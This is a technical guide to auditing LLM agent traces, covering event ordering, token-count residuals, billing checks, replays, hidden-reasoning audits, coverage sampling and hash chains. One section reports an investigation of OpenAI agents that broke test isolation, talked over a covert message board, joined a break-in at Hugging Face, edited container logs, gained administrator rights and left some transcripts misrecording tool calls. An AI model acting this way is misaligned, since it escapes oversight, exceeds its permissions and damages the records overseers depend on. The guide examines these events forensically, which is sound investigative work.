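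Most operators can start with a simpler method, which is to add trace context to messages between agents, as an MCP client does to its requests. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that does this, `llmmas-otel`. The receiver records how the send and the receipt are related. The send and receive spans have fields for the message's identifier, its hash and both agents, which give a reader the evidence needed to apply Lamport's second rule.

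The tool can also inject faults, and Seyedghorban and colleagues measured their effect on running time when they validated it. They ran 30 programming tasks five times under each condition and added a one-second delay to either a model call or a message. In ChatDev, a system of several software-writing agents, delaying one message lengthened the run by 59.2 seconds on average, but the median increase was 6.6 seconds. A few very long runs probably raised the average, and some of the increase may be ordinary variation between runs.

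These tests don't measure whether the traces recovered the correct order. An operator could use the tool to check this by delaying a known message by one second and confirming that the receive span starts at least one second after the harness tried to send it.

### Retries, cancelled calls and background jobs

When a harness retries requests, they can take effect out of order. Suppose a harness sends a request to set a customer's delivery date to June 14, gets no reply and retries successfully. The user then asks for June 21, and the harness updates the date. If the first request was stuck in a queue, it may take effect last and restore June 14. A trace that keeps only the successful attempts won't show why the date is wrong. Each attempt needs its own record, which a later success shouldn't overwrite.

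The recorded end time of a cancelled call usually marks only when the harness stopped waiting. *Agentao* describes a harness that records an outcome for every call it starts, including cancelled ones, and gives the model an explicit result message. The harness can pass a cancellation on only to tools that support it, so a database update marked "cancelled" at 2.0 seconds may still finish at 2.4.

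According to *Atomix* (2026), agents can try several plans in parallel with real tool calls, and the plans they drop leave effects behind. If the trace viewer shows only the chosen plan, readers can't see what caused those effects.

Background jobs can keep running after the agent replies. Under OpenTelemetry's rules, ending a parent span doesn't end its children, and a span that schedules a job may end before the job starts. Suppose an agent starts a deployment at minute 2 and the tool returns "started". At minute 3 the agent tells the user that the new version is live, and at minute 5 the deployment fails. Someone who opens the finished trace sees a failed deployment and a claim of success, and may accuse the agent of hiding the failure. The agent couldn't have known about the failure at minute 3, but it claimed more than the tool's output supported.

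### Rebuilding dependencies from a log

Many existing traces are plain chronological lists without links between results and later actions. Wu, Castelo and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTTRAILS*, describe a prototype that tries to recover those links afterwards. It first looks for exact references, such as a file name or storage identifier that appears in one tool's response and in a later tool's arguments. If $K(e_j)$ is the set of identifying strings for an output $e_j$ of call $j$, the prototype links that output to a later call $i$ when

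$$K(e_j) \cap \mathrm{refs}(\mathrm{args}_i) \neq \varnothing, \quad j < i$$

The prototype stores weaker matches, such as a shared value or search term, only as candidates. A language model can then propose changes to the links, and the prototype accepts those that keep the graph valid and in chronological order. The three types of evidence stay separate, so a reader can ignore the guesses.

In one demonstration, the prototype processed the trace of a physics calculation. The graph showed several constants feeding into one intermediate value, which two later calculations then used. These relationships were hard to find in the list.

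There is little evidence yet of how accurate the links are. Wu and colleagues annotated 234 dependencies by hand in 10 traces and call the preliminary results "promising", but they give no error rates. They also acknowledge that the field lacks benchmarks with known correct dependencies.

The method has two limits that better matching won't remove. It assumes the log is in the correct order, so in the `datepicker.js` example it couldn't link the edit to the read that followed it, because the read comes first in the log. It also can't detect influence that leaves nothing to match in later tool calls, such as when an agent reads a warning and decides against deleting a file. Reconstructed links are useful for finding steps to examine, but they don't prove that a result caused an action.

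### Fields that settle the order

Recording a few extra fields during the run is much more reliable than reconstructing the order later.

| Field | What it settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence number from one counter in the harness | The order of events in the harness | The order of events on other machines |
| Tool-call identifier and attempt number | Which request and attempt a result belongs to | When the attempt took effect |
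| Links from each model input to the results it contains | What the model could have known | Whether the model used it |
| Message identifier, recorded by sender and receiver | That the sending came before the receipt | The order of events not connected by messages |
| Monotonic clock readings | How long an operation took | The order of events on different machines |

The harness should number the start and end of each call separately, since one number per span can't show that two calls overlapped.

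A computer can set its ordinary clock back to correct it, but a monotonic clock only moves forward. If the computer sets the ordinary clock back 30 seconds during the 21-second test run, subtracting the start timestamp from the end timestamp gives a duration of −9 seconds. According to Dynatrace, an observability company, current OpenTelemetry SDKs use monotonic clocks where possible. The trace still needs ordinary timestamps so that readers can compare it with other records.

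OpenTelemetry's span links can connect a model input to the tool results it contains, even across traces. But a span holds only 128 links by default, and a call late in a long run may contain hundreds of results, so it is better to link only the results added since the previous input. After a compaction, the harness should write a new list of everything that remains in the input.

For the two parallel calls, the harness's record could look like this:

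```text
seq 41   response complete   call_a read_file, call_b edit_file
seq 42   dispatched          call_a, attempt 1
seq 43   dispatched          call_b, attempt 1
seq 44   returned            call_b after 0.9 s, hash of edited file 7c2e
seq 45   returned            call_a after 1.3 s, hash of file read 7c2e
seq 46   model input built   adds results of call_a, call_b
```

The matching hashes show that the read returned the edited file, so the edit came first. The return order alone wouldn't prove this, because a read can finish early and return late. Entry 46 shows that the model had neither result until its next call.

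## Checking a trace against token counts, bills and replays

With each response, a model provider returns a usage record, its count of the call's tokens by type. The provider counts the input its server processed, whatever the harness logged, so the count can reveal text that the trace lacks. To use it, a reader works through five steps:

1. Rebuild the input of one call from the trace, including the instructions, tool definitions, messages and images.
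2. Count its tokens.
3. Find the total input in the usage record.
4. Subtract, and look for an explanation of the difference.
5. Add up the input of all calls and compare the sum with the bill.

### Counting the recorded input

For an open-weight model, the operator can count tokens with the chat template and tokenizer used in the run. For a closed model, the provider's counting service is the best option. OpenAI says its service returns the exact number of tokens the model will receive, including those that mark roles and message boundaries. A local tokenizer works for plain text, but OpenAI warns that it can miss message structure, tools, schemas, images and files.

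Since Anthropic's counts are estimates, a difference of a few tokens means little. In Anthropic's examples, a greeting with a one-line system prompt comes to 14 tokens, while a one-line question with a single small tool comes to 403. Much of the second figure is probably the system prompt that Anthropic adds when a request contains tools. The service can therefore count text that the trace doesn't contain, so the counts may match completely even though the trace lacks that text.

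A reader can measure one part of the input by counting the request's tokens with and without that part, then subtracting. For requests with hosted tools, Anthropic's token-counting service covers only the first time the model runs. If the model searches the web and then continues, the usage record will show more tokens than the estimate, even if the trace is complete.

### What the input total includes

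Providers can store their computation for the beginning of a prompt and reuse it in later calls. They charge different prices for tokens read from this cache, tokens written to it and ordinary tokens, so the usage record lists them separately. OpenAI's documentation on prompt caching and Anthropic's *Prompt caching* use the field name `input_tokens` for different quantities.

| Tokens | OpenAI | Anthropic |
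|---|---|---|
| Read from the cache | Included in `input_tokens`, and repeated in `cached_tokens` | Left out of `input_tokens`, and listed in `cache_read_input_tokens` |
| Written to the cache | Included in `input_tokens`, and repeated in `cache_write_tokens` | Left out of `input_tokens`, and listed in `cache_creation_input_tokens` |
| New reasoning | Included in the output total, and repeated in `reasoning_tokens` | No separate field in the sample records |
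| Images | Included in the input | Included in the input |

In OpenAI's worked example, an input of 12,000 tokens includes 4,000 read from the cache and 7,000 written to it, which leaves 1,000 ordinary tokens. In Anthropic's example, a question of 50 tokens about a cached document of 200,000 has an `input_tokens` value of 50, and the reader has to add the cache fields to get 200,050. Another sample on Anthropic's page could mislead a reader, because its `input_tokens` value of 2,048 happens to equal the sum of its two cache fields. The explicit formula on the page is the better guide:

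$$\text{total input} = \text{cache read} + \text{cache written} + \text{input\_tokens}$$

Some providers also count tokens by media type. The records in xAI's *Prompt Caching* have fields for text, image and audio tokens, and an older OpenAI sample has one for audio tokens. The total already includes these counts, as it does with OpenAI's cache fields.

A gateway can change the usage format. According to LiteLLM's *Prompt Caching*, the gateway returns usage in OpenAI's format for the providers it supports, so a logged record for a Claude model may follow OpenAI's rule. Comparing the cache-read count with `input_tokens` can settle which rule applies. If the cache-read count is larger, `input_tokens` can't be the total.

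Output tokens need a similar check. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) includes an OpenAI record with 2,950 output tokens, 2,624 of them for reasoning. The logged answer should therefore be about 326 tokens long. A much shorter one would suggest that the trace is missing part of the answer or a tool call.

### The input of call 8

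Suppose that Claude Opus 4.6 serves the example run. The usage record for call 8 lists 4,100 uncached tokens, 46,300 read from the cache and 2,500 written to it:

$$4{,}100 + 46{,}300 + 2{,}500 = 52{,}900$$

Instrumentation that copied only `input_tokens` would store 4,100, and the trace would then seem to contain far more text than the model read.

The logged messages account for 41,200 tokens and the tool definitions for 8,900. The residual, which is the part of the input that the trace doesn't explain, is

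$$r_8 = 52{,}900 - (41{,}200 + 8{,}900) = 2{,}800$$

Many things could explain 2,800 tokens, so the reader should calculate the residual for the neighboring calls too:

| Call | Residual | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,076 | |
| 6 | 1,170 | +94 |
| 7 | 1,264 | +94 |
| 8 | 2,800 | +1,536 |
| 9 | 794 | −2,006 |
| 10 | 888 | +94 |

The regular increase of 94 tokens suggests that the harness adds a short reminder to each tool result. The jump at call 8 coincides with the screenshot, and 1,536 tokens is exactly what Anthropic's size rules give for a 3,000 by 2,000 pixel screenshot on an older Claude model. Call 8 has six reminders, or 564 tokens, because the screenshot came without one. The remaining 700 tokens are also present at call 1 and after the compaction, so they are probably the harness's instructions. The token count dropped at call 9 because the compaction removed the screenshot and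 the old reminders.

The numbers fit, but only the request body or the harness's source code can reveal the wording of the reminder and the instructions.

### What the pattern of the residual suggests

| Pattern | Likely causes | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The same at every call | Instructions or provider text that every request contains | The instructions of that harness version |
| Grows with the number of messages | Reminders, or markers around each message | The growth per message |
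| Grows with the amount of text | The wrong tokenizer | A recount with the right one |
| Jumps and stays high | An image, a document or newly loaded tool definitions | What the agent opened or loaded just before |
| Jumps for a single call | Notes retrieved from memory for that call | The memory store's log |
| Below zero | History that the harness or provider shortened, or reasoning it dropped | Compaction events and context settings |

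A gap caused by using the wrong tokenizer is easy to mistake for missing text. If the tokenizer counts 5% too few tokens and puts the messages at 41,200, it leaves a false residual of almost 2,200 tokens, which is most of the gap the reader has to explain at call 8.

A negative residual means the trace contains text the model didn't receive. One cause is a deprecated OpenAI setting, `truncation: auto`, which drops items from the beginning of the conversation when it gets too long. OpenAI says this can begin earlier than expected on some models because the server first reserves room for the output. Another cause is the removal of earlier reasoning from the input. Anthropic's older Opus models remove it when the user sends a new message, while Opus 4.5 and later Opus models keep it by default. Two runs with identical logs can therefore have different residuals.

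### Equal counts with different text

A residual of zero shows that two inputs have the same length, but their text can differ. If the trace contains "the library counts months from 1" but the model received "from 0", the counts will probably be equal. Two large errors can also cancel out, for example when a provider clears 2,000 tokens of old results and a memory system adds 2,000 tokens of notes.

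A token count also doesn't show the order of the text. Starting with GPT-6.2, OpenAI places the `instructions` field after the conversation instead of near the start. A reader who rebuilds the input for these models in the old order can match the token count and still have the wrong input.

An operator can use the provider's cache for a stricter test, because a provider reuses stored computation only if the beginning of the new request is identical to the beginning of an earlier one. For call 8, the test would work as follows:

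1. Soon after the call, the harness rebuilds the request from the trace, with the same settings and cache markers.
2. It sends the request with `max_tokens: 0`, which makes Anthropic's server process the input without writing any output.
3. It compares the cache-read count with the 48,800 tokens that call 8 read from the cache or wrote to it.

If the count is 48,800, the recorded text matches the original up to that point. The test doesn't cover the last 4,100 tokens or any text that the provider adds to both requests. At Opus 4.6 prices, it costs about 4.5 cents. The harness has to run it automatically, because Anthropic's cache lasts only five minutes by default. Anthropic rejects requests for zero output with some settings, including extended thinking with a fixed budget.

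A lower cached-token count doesn't prove that the text differs, because the cached copy may have expired or, with OpenAI, the request may have reached a machine that doesn't hold it.

Both companies have a diagnostic tool that compares two requests directly. Anthropic's *Cache diagnostics* describes a beta feature that stores hashes of each request and reports whether the first difference lies in the model, the system prompt, the tools or the messages. The comparison works even if the cache is no longer available. Anthropic built the feature to explain unexpected costs, but an operator could also use it to compare a rebuilt request with the original, provided the feature was switched on for the original call.

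OpenAI's *Prompt cache diagnostics* lists more detailed reasons, such as `tools_changed`, `context_compacted` and `input_changed`. Another, `model_changed`, covers cases where routing, an experiment or a fallback sent the request to a different model. It could reveal the model switch at call 10 of the example run, which might not appear in the response. OpenAI's tool reports only the first difference it classifies, may miss some differences, and keeps its records only briefly.

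### Comparing the sum with the bill

Usage records only help with calls that the trace contains, but a bill covers every call the provider charged for, so it can reveal a missing one. Anthropic explains that a harness such as Claude Code resends the full context with every request, so the bill has to be compared with the sum over all calls. If the 12 inputs in the example run total 326,000 tokens, that is the input figure to compare with the bill, rather than the largest single input of 52,900.

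| Model | Input tokens in the trace | Input tokens on the bill | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main model | 326,000 | 361,900 | 35,900 |
| Small model | 0 | 56,900 | 56,900 |

If call 5 had an input of 35,900 tokens, the first difference suggests that the connection broke after the provider had processed the call, and that the harness retried and logged only the second attempt. The second difference is close to the 56,400 tokens of history before the compaction plus a short request for a summary, so the trace probably lacks the summarizing call. If the provider writes the summary itself, the tokens used for it may appear only in a part of the usage record that the instrumentation didn't copy.

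Bills usually combine all the calls made with an account or key, so this comparison is much easier if the agent has its own key. Small differences can come from tokens that Anthropic adds but doesn't bill for. Fixed-price subscriptions may not provide token totals.

Comparing tokens of each type is better than comparing amounts of money, because a bill can grow fourfold with no additional calls if the cache isn't used. At Opus 4.6 prices, the input of call 8 costs 5.9 cents with the cache and would cost 26.5 cents without it.

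A fault in LiteLLM's gateway had a similar effect in July 2026. *Incident Report* (Wang, Dholakia and Jaffer, 2026) describes how two versions of the gateway broke caching for Claude Code sessions on Amazon Bedrock. Among customers who reported the problem, the share of input read from the cache fell from about 90% to between 25% and 45%, and teams' daily spending rose two- to threefold. Someone who compared only dollar amounts might have wrongly suspected that the traces were missing calls.

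### Auditing hidden reasoning tokens

The usage record and the bill both come from the provider, so agreement between them doesn't establish that the hidden reasoning was as long as reported. Two research designs are intended to check its length without revealing the reasoning text.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CoIn*, consider a provider that reports too many tokens or pads the reasoning with cheap filler. Their audit has two parts, and a trusted third party carries it out:

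- **Counting.** The provider turns every reasoning token into a numerical fingerprint, using a model that the auditor chose. It commits to the full set with a combined hash, as in the scheme for hidden operations described earlier, and the auditor checks randomly chosen fingerprints against that commitment.
- **Relevance.** Two small classifiers judge whether the sampled tokens fit the surrounding block of text, and whether the block fits the final answer. The audit starts with 30% of the blocks and continues if the result is unfavorable.

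The researchers tested CoIn by adding filler to reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model. CoIn's best average detection rate was 94.7%, when there was three times as much filler as real reasoning. A provider that cheated on this scale would charge for four times the real amount of reasoning. With 10% filler, the detection rate was only 40.1%.

Honest providers can also fail the audit. The classifier that compares blocks with the answer misjudged about 12% of genuine blocks, partly because real reasoning includes dead ends that contribute nothing to the answer. If CoIn wrongly flags a response, the provider has to disclose the original reasoning to clear itself. The tests used random tokens, repeated text and passages from elsewhere as filler, but not new, relevant text from a cheap model, which would probably be harder to detect.

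Wang, Sun and colleagues, some of whom also worked on CoIn, object that hashes give little assurance when the provider controls the whole process. Their alternative, PALACE, estimates the length of the reasoning from the prompt and the answer alone. A small language model learns to do this from examples with known lengths. For a true length $y$ and an estimate $\hat{y}$, its reward during training is

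$$R = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{|\hat{y} - y|}{|y|}\right)$$

A separate component sorts each prompt by subject and selects a version of the estimator trained for that subject.

The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it was within 33% of the true length. Depending on the estimator and the subject, between 34% and 88% of estimates were. Errors partly cancel over many calls. For one estimator, the average error on mathematics problems was 36%, but the error in the total was 7%. On medical questions the total was off by 17%, so a provider could overstate its counts by 10% without being detected.

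A much simpler method used only the lengths of the prompt and answer. It estimated the totals with errors of 1% to 2% and was more accurate than PALACE with its 3-billion-parameter Qwen estimator in all four subjects. Wang and colleagues attribute the simple method's accuracy to memorized averages. If so, it could fail as soon as customers ask different kinds of questions.

| | CoIn | PALACE |
|---|---|---|
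| What the provider must supply | Hashes for each response, and fingerprints on request | A set of genuine prompts, reasoning and answers |
| What the auditor must assume | That the model really produced the text behind the fingerprints | That the supplied examples are honest and resemble the customer's prompts |
| Main weakness | Small amounts of filler | Large errors on single responses |

Neither audit has been tested on a commercial provider's hidden reasoning or on the long histories of agents. Unless providers start cooperating, customers have to treat the reasoning token count as an unverified claim.

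### Replaying a call

In a replay, the operator sends the recorded input to the same model again and compares the new output with the recorded one. The operator shouldn't run any tools the model requests, because running them could have real effects and wouldn't help check the input.

OpenAI doesn't guarantee that identical requests produce identical outputs, even at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most probable token and replays seem most reliable. Outputs can differ partly because a server processes requests in batches of changing size, which affects how it rounds numbers. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and all later text can then differ.

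For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Thinking Machines Lab sent the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman to an open-weight Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. The most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the lab made the calculation independent of batch size, all 1,000 answers were the same.

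In that experiment, two runs with identical input had less than an 8% chance of producing identical output. A mismatch somewhere in a long output is therefore almost no evidence that the recorded input is wrong, though a difference in the first few tokens would be stronger evidence. The result comes from one question and one model, so operators need to measure the normal variation in their own system.

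For agents, it is more useful to compare actions over several replays. For example, a trace of the subagents that refused to edit code could lack the reminder that caused the refusals. Suppose the complete input leads to a refusal 60% of the time. The chance of no refusals in five replays would then be $0.4^5$, or about 1%, so seeing none would be good evidence that the recorded input is incomplete. This holds only if the replays use the same model version, because an update could also end the refusals.

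A replay that matches the recorded output doesn't prove that the trace is complete, because a replay can reveal missing text only if that text affects the output. In call 3 of the example run, the model outputs a request for the project's tests, and it would probably do so with or without the harness's reminders. A replay of that call would therefore probably match even if the trace had left the reminders out.

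### The probability of the recorded output

An operator who has the model's weights can use a stronger test. Instead of generating a new output, the operator gives the model the recorded input $p$ and the recorded output $a$, and calculates how probable the model considers each output token:

$$\log P(a \mid p) = \sum_t \log P(a_t \mid p, a_{<t})$$

Here $a_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $a_{<t}$ is the output before it. The model predicts each token from the recorded text before it, so a mismatch at one token doesn't affect the comparison of later ones. At temperature zero, almost every recorded token should be the model's most probable one, with exceptions only where two tokens are nearly tied.

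Suppose a recorded output names the file `legacy-dates.js`, which appears nowhere in the recorded input (the probabilities are invented):

| Input | Probability of the file name |
|---|---|
| As recorded | 0.00002 |
| With a note from the memory store added | 0.6 |

The file name is 30,000 times more probable with the note in the input than without it. This is strong evidence that the model read the note or something very similar, but it doesn't establish the exact wording. At higher temperatures, a model sometimes picks an improbable token by chance, so comparing two possible inputs is more reliable than judging a single low probability.

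The test needs the same weights, template and number format as the run, and preferably the original token IDs. Even then, different software gives slightly different probabilities, but Yang and colleagues measured an average gap of at most 0.021 in log-probability, compared with about 10.3 in the file name example. If the operator stored log-probabilities during the run, they can compare them with those from the replay and look for the first position where the gap is unusually large.

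## Estimating what is missing and stating what the trace supports

The checks so far find particular gaps in a trace. To estimate how much is missing overall, a reader can sample events from a record of the run made independently of the trace, then look for each one in the trace. The share found is an estimate of coverage, the share of all the run's events that the trace contains.

### Sampling from an outside record

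The outside record has to list individual events and come from a separate program. A gateway's log, a payment company's receipts or a process recorder could all work. The procedure has four steps:

1. Define what counts as one event, and choose the period.
2. Draw a random sample of events from the outside record.
3. Search the trace for each event. Note whether it contains the exact action, only the run that the action came from, or neither.
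4. Group the missing events by cause.

A reader can also sample events from the trace and look for them in the outside record. This can uncover invented entries, such as a request that the documentation server never received, but not missing ones, because an event missing from the trace can't be sampled from it.

An event can also seem missing because the search failed. If the trace has coverage $c$, and the search finds a share $s$ of the events that are in the trace, the reader will find a share

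$$f = c \cdot s$$

With $f = 0.90$ and $s = 0.95$, the real coverage is about 95%. The reader can measure $s$ by searching for events they already know are in the trace.

### The METR and Redwood Research investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation during a cybersecurity test found a way to exchange messages, and many of them took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' behavior on site at OpenAI for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organization.

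The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the agents' message board. The board was a suitable outside record because it consisted of directory names in a package repository's cache, which existed whether or not a transcript recorded the action that created them. They sampled 100 messages from July 7 to 13 and used a language model to search the transcripts for the action that wrote each one.

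| Result of the search | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the exact action | 93 |
| Found the likely agent, but its transcript ended before the message | 3 |
| Found the agent, but a container reset had removed that period | 2 |
| Found the likely agent, but not the action, for unknown reasons | 1 |
| Found the agent that probably wrote a script that sent the message, but not the moment of sending | 1 |
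| Found no agent | 1 |

These rows add up to 101, but the report's text counts six messages with a known agent and no known action, which gives 100, a difference too small to affect the conclusions. Wijk and colleagues estimate that the agents in their transcripts wrote well over 95% of the board's messages, but that the transcripts contain only a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. A collection can therefore include almost every agent and still lack part of what those agents did.

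Container resets caused some of the gaps. A reset returned an agent's working environment and memory to an earlier state and removed the recent part of its transcript, but its messages stayed on the board. One agent noticed messages of its own that it didn't remember sending. Its transcript matched what the model could remember but left out some of what the agent had done. The investigators used the timing of the resets to calculate that 7.5% of the agents' running time was lost after they found the board. They lowered this estimate to 3–4% of activity, but OpenAI redacted the reasons, so outsiders can't check the correction.

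The investigators sampled only messages that weren't files, so their estimate doesn't directly cover file uploads. About 87% of the entries in their copy of the board were pieces of files, because agents split each file into hundreds or thousands of entries. A random sample of all entries would have measured mostly how well the transcripts covered a few thousand uploads.

An earlier estimate had changed the investigation. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators sampled 15 messages about the attack and traced only three to an agent in that set. OpenAI traced six with a more detailed search, then repeated the test with about 300 such messages and traced 25%. It later supplied 1,196 transcripts, selected with a simple search for the board's name. Without the outside record, the first set could easily have seemed complete.

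Even the final figure applies only to activity on the board. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and the search for the board's name left out those that never used it. An investigator could better estimate coverage of the attack itself by sampling from Hugging Face's records. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events.

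A transcript can include an event but describe it incorrectly. In about 7% of the transcripts, some recorded tool calls didn't match what had actually run, although all the cases Wijk and colleagues found were small tests. OpenAI, however, reported that no such attempt it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately see. The two accounts may refer to different logs, since the transcripts OpenAI gave the investigators may not be the ones its monitors read. Wijk and colleagues didn't see OpenAI's report before publication and didn't try to confirm it.

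### Rebuilding the times of actions

The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. Wijk and colleagues rebuilt them from moments when an agent happened to learn the real time, for example by running the `date` command. Between two such moments, they assumed that every transcript entry took equally long. If entry $a$ happened at time $t_a$ and entry $b$ at $t_b$, the estimate for an entry $i$ between them is

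$$t_i = t_a + \frac{i-a}{b-a}\,(t_b - t_a)$$

Suppose entry 100 happened at 14:00 and entry 140 at 14:20. The formula puts entry 110 at 14:05. If a single tool call before entry 110 took 12 of the 20 minutes, the real time was about 14:14.

The investigators tested the method by hiding known times and estimating them from their neighbors. Across about 139,000 cases, the median error was 12 seconds, 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, and the worst was about nine hours off. This test favors the method because known times tend to occur close together.

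They also asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20 actions. The ten times they had read directly from a transcript were correct to within seconds, and the ten they had estimated with the formula were correct to within a few minutes. Estimates this accurate can establish which day or hour an agent joined the attack, but they usually can't establish which of two agents acted first if the actions were a minute apart.

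### The uncertainty of a sample

If a reader finds 90 of 100 sampled events, the real coverage could be somewhat higher or lower than 90%. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values. For a share $\hat{p}$ found among $n$ sampled events, its limits are

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

where $z = 1.96$ for a 95% interval. With $\hat{p} = 0.9$ and $n = 100$, this is $0.885 \pm 0.060$, or about 83% to 94%. The more familiar formula, $\hat{p} \pm z\sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})/n}$, fails when the reader finds every event, because it then gives 100% with no uncertainty at all.

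| Events found | Events sampled | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 20 | 70–97% |
| 90 | 100 | 83–94% |
| 900 | 1,000 | 88–92% |
| 93 | 100 | 86–97% |
| 99 | 100 | 95–99.8% |
| 100 | 100 | 96–100% |

The rows for 93 and 99 match the investigation's results for actions and agents. The sample is therefore consistent with the claim of a bit over 90% coverage, but on its own it would also be consistent with 87%. Wijk and colleagues also estimated the losses from resets separately, which gave the claim some further support.

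The formula assumes that the reader draws events independently from the whole record. Checking ten events from each of ten runs gives less information than checking 100 independent events, because a run that ends early can lose all ten. If events in the same run have a correlation of 0.3, those 100 events give about as much information as $100/(1 + 9 \cdot 0.3) \approx 27$ independent ones, and the interval for an observed rate of 90% widens to 73–97%.

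Coverage also limits claims that something didn't happen. At 90% coverage, a trace has a 10% chance of missing a typical event. If an agent did something three times and the losses were independent, the chance of missing all three would be 0.1%. The actual chance is often much higher, since one reset or early cutoff can remove all three.

### Events missing from both records

An estimate based on a sample of the outside record can't account for events missing from that record. Wijk and colleagues found that agents also communicated in other parts of the package repository, through an external service, and through Hugging Face datasets. If the transcripts also lacked some of those exchanges, sampling the main board could not have revealed the gap.

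OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unauthorized communication through the repository. The investigators thought this plausible but didn't check it carefully. Suppose the figure was exactly 95%, and the transcripts contained 93% of the board's messages. They would then contain between 88% and 93% of all the unauthorized communication, depending on whether they included none or all of the 5% outside the board.

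Statisticians sometimes estimate the events that both records missed from the overlap between the two. If $n_1$ events appear in the trace, $n_2$ in the outside record and $m$ in both, and each record misses events independently of the other, the estimated number missing from both is

$$\frac{(n_1 - m)(n_2 - m)}{m}$$

If the trace contains 95 events, the outside record contains 100, and 90 appear in both, the estimated number missing from both is about half an event. But agent records often lose the same events. If a machine crash erases another 20 events from both records, those events appear in none of the three counts, so the estimate stays the same. A reader should therefore treat the estimate as a minimum and prefer an outside record kept on a different machine, under a different administrator.

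### Later changes to a log

Coverage estimates assume that nobody has changed either record since the run. A hash chain can reveal such changes. Each log entry $e_i$ gets a hash that also depends on the previous hash:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \parallel e_i)$$

If someone edits entry 5 in a hash-chained log, its hash no longer matches, and neither does any later one. But someone who controls the whole log can recalculate that hash and every later one. They can also delete the last ten entries and leave a shorter chain that is still valid. The operator therefore needs to keep the latest hash and the number of entries somewhere that person can't write to.

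| Method | What it can establish | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Hash chain | Nobody changed, removed or reordered entries up to a saved hash | A copy of that hash outside the log |
| Digital signature | The holder of a key signed exactly this text | The agent and other outsiders had no access to the key |
| Separately held log | The original still matches a copy made at the time | Different people control the two copies |

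None of these methods can correct an entry that was false when it was written. They also can't show that the program recorded every event, because a download the program didn't record has no entry to protect.

The July incident shows why it matters who can write to a log. Agents edited log files inside their own containers, but this didn't affect the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues read, because a separate mechanism wrote those. The message board was less secure, because agents gained administrator rights on the system that hosted it on July 19, the day before OpenAI copied it. The investigators saw no successful edits or deletions in their transcripts, but they had no transcripts from July 19, so they write that they can't rule out changes to the board.

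Deleting private text can also break a hash chain. To avoid this, the operator can store the text separately and put only its keyed hash in the chained entry. The chain then remains valid after the text is deleted, and the entry still shows that some text existed.

### Recorded, withheld, lost or never captured

An empty field for a tool result can mean several things, and each calls for a different response:

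| Mark | Meaning | What an investigator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded | The evidence is available | Check its accuracy |
| Withheld by policy | It exists or existed, but someone chose not to store or share it | Ask whoever made that choice |
| Lost | A program captured it, and it later disappeared | Look for backups and other copies |
| Never captured | No instrumentation covered it | Look for effects elsewhere |

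In the July case, a reader could easily have marked the exact action times as never captured, because they were missing from the transcripts. That reader wouldn't have asked OpenAI for them. OpenAI could retrieve 20 of the times on request, but said that rebuilding the rest would take too much time and computing.

The harness should record the reason for a gap when the gap occurs. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) describes a run in which the harness dispatched an action and it took effect, but no program saved the result. The event stream records these three facts separately, so a later reader can identify the gap instead of assuming that the action failed. Jarmak also recommends keeping an append-only source record and building summaries from it as separate copies. If a program rewrites the only copy, nobody can restore what it removed.

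### A fidelity statement for the example run

A fidelity statement lists what a trace contains, what it lacks and which conclusions it can support. Suppose the example run used a gateway that logged the time and token count of each request but no text, and that no process recorder was running. The statement could then look like this (the details are invented):

```text
run         date picker fix, 12 model calls in the trace
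trace       written by the harness, content capture on, no sampling
compared    gateway log, provider's bill, project repository
coverage    12 of the 14 model requests in the gateway log
order       sequence numbers from the harness, no gaps
integrity   last hash saved on another machine at 14:10, matches
```

| Evidence | Mark | Details |
|---|---|---|
| The 12 requests and their responses | Recorded | Full text, and the screenshot as sent |
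| A customer's e-mail address in the test output | Withheld by policy | Replaced with a keyed hash |
| The model's full reasoning, and text the provider added | Withheld by policy | The provider returns only a summary of the reasoning |
| The first attempt at call 5 | Lost | The harness overwrote it after the retry |
| The request for a summary after call 8 | Never captured | The gateway log has only its time and size |
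| Programs that the test command started | Never captured | No process recorder |
| Work inside the documentation server | Never captured | No instrumentation on the server |

| Conclusion | Evidence it needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The agent edited the shared date module after call 9 | The tool call, and the file before and after | Supported |
| The harness's request for call 9 lacked the instruction to leave that module alone | The full request | Supported |
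| The summarizing model received that instruction and dropped it | The request for the summary | Unknown |
| The tests downloaded nothing | A process or network record of the whole test run | Unknown |
| The documentation server returned the complete page | The server's log, or the page as it was then | Unknown |
| The trace contains every model call | The gateway log or the bill | False, two are missing |

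The coverage line needs no Wilson interval because the operator compared every request in the gateway log rather than a sample. It doesn't account for requests that bypassed the gateway. The bill provides a check for those requests, since its extra tokens match the two missing calls.

The third conclusion is the most useful for the developer to settle. If the summarizing model never received the instruction, the harness built the request badly. If it did, the developer needs a better prompt for the summary or a different model. The gateway log doesn't show which happened, but the compaction event described earlier would, because it includes the full summarizing request.

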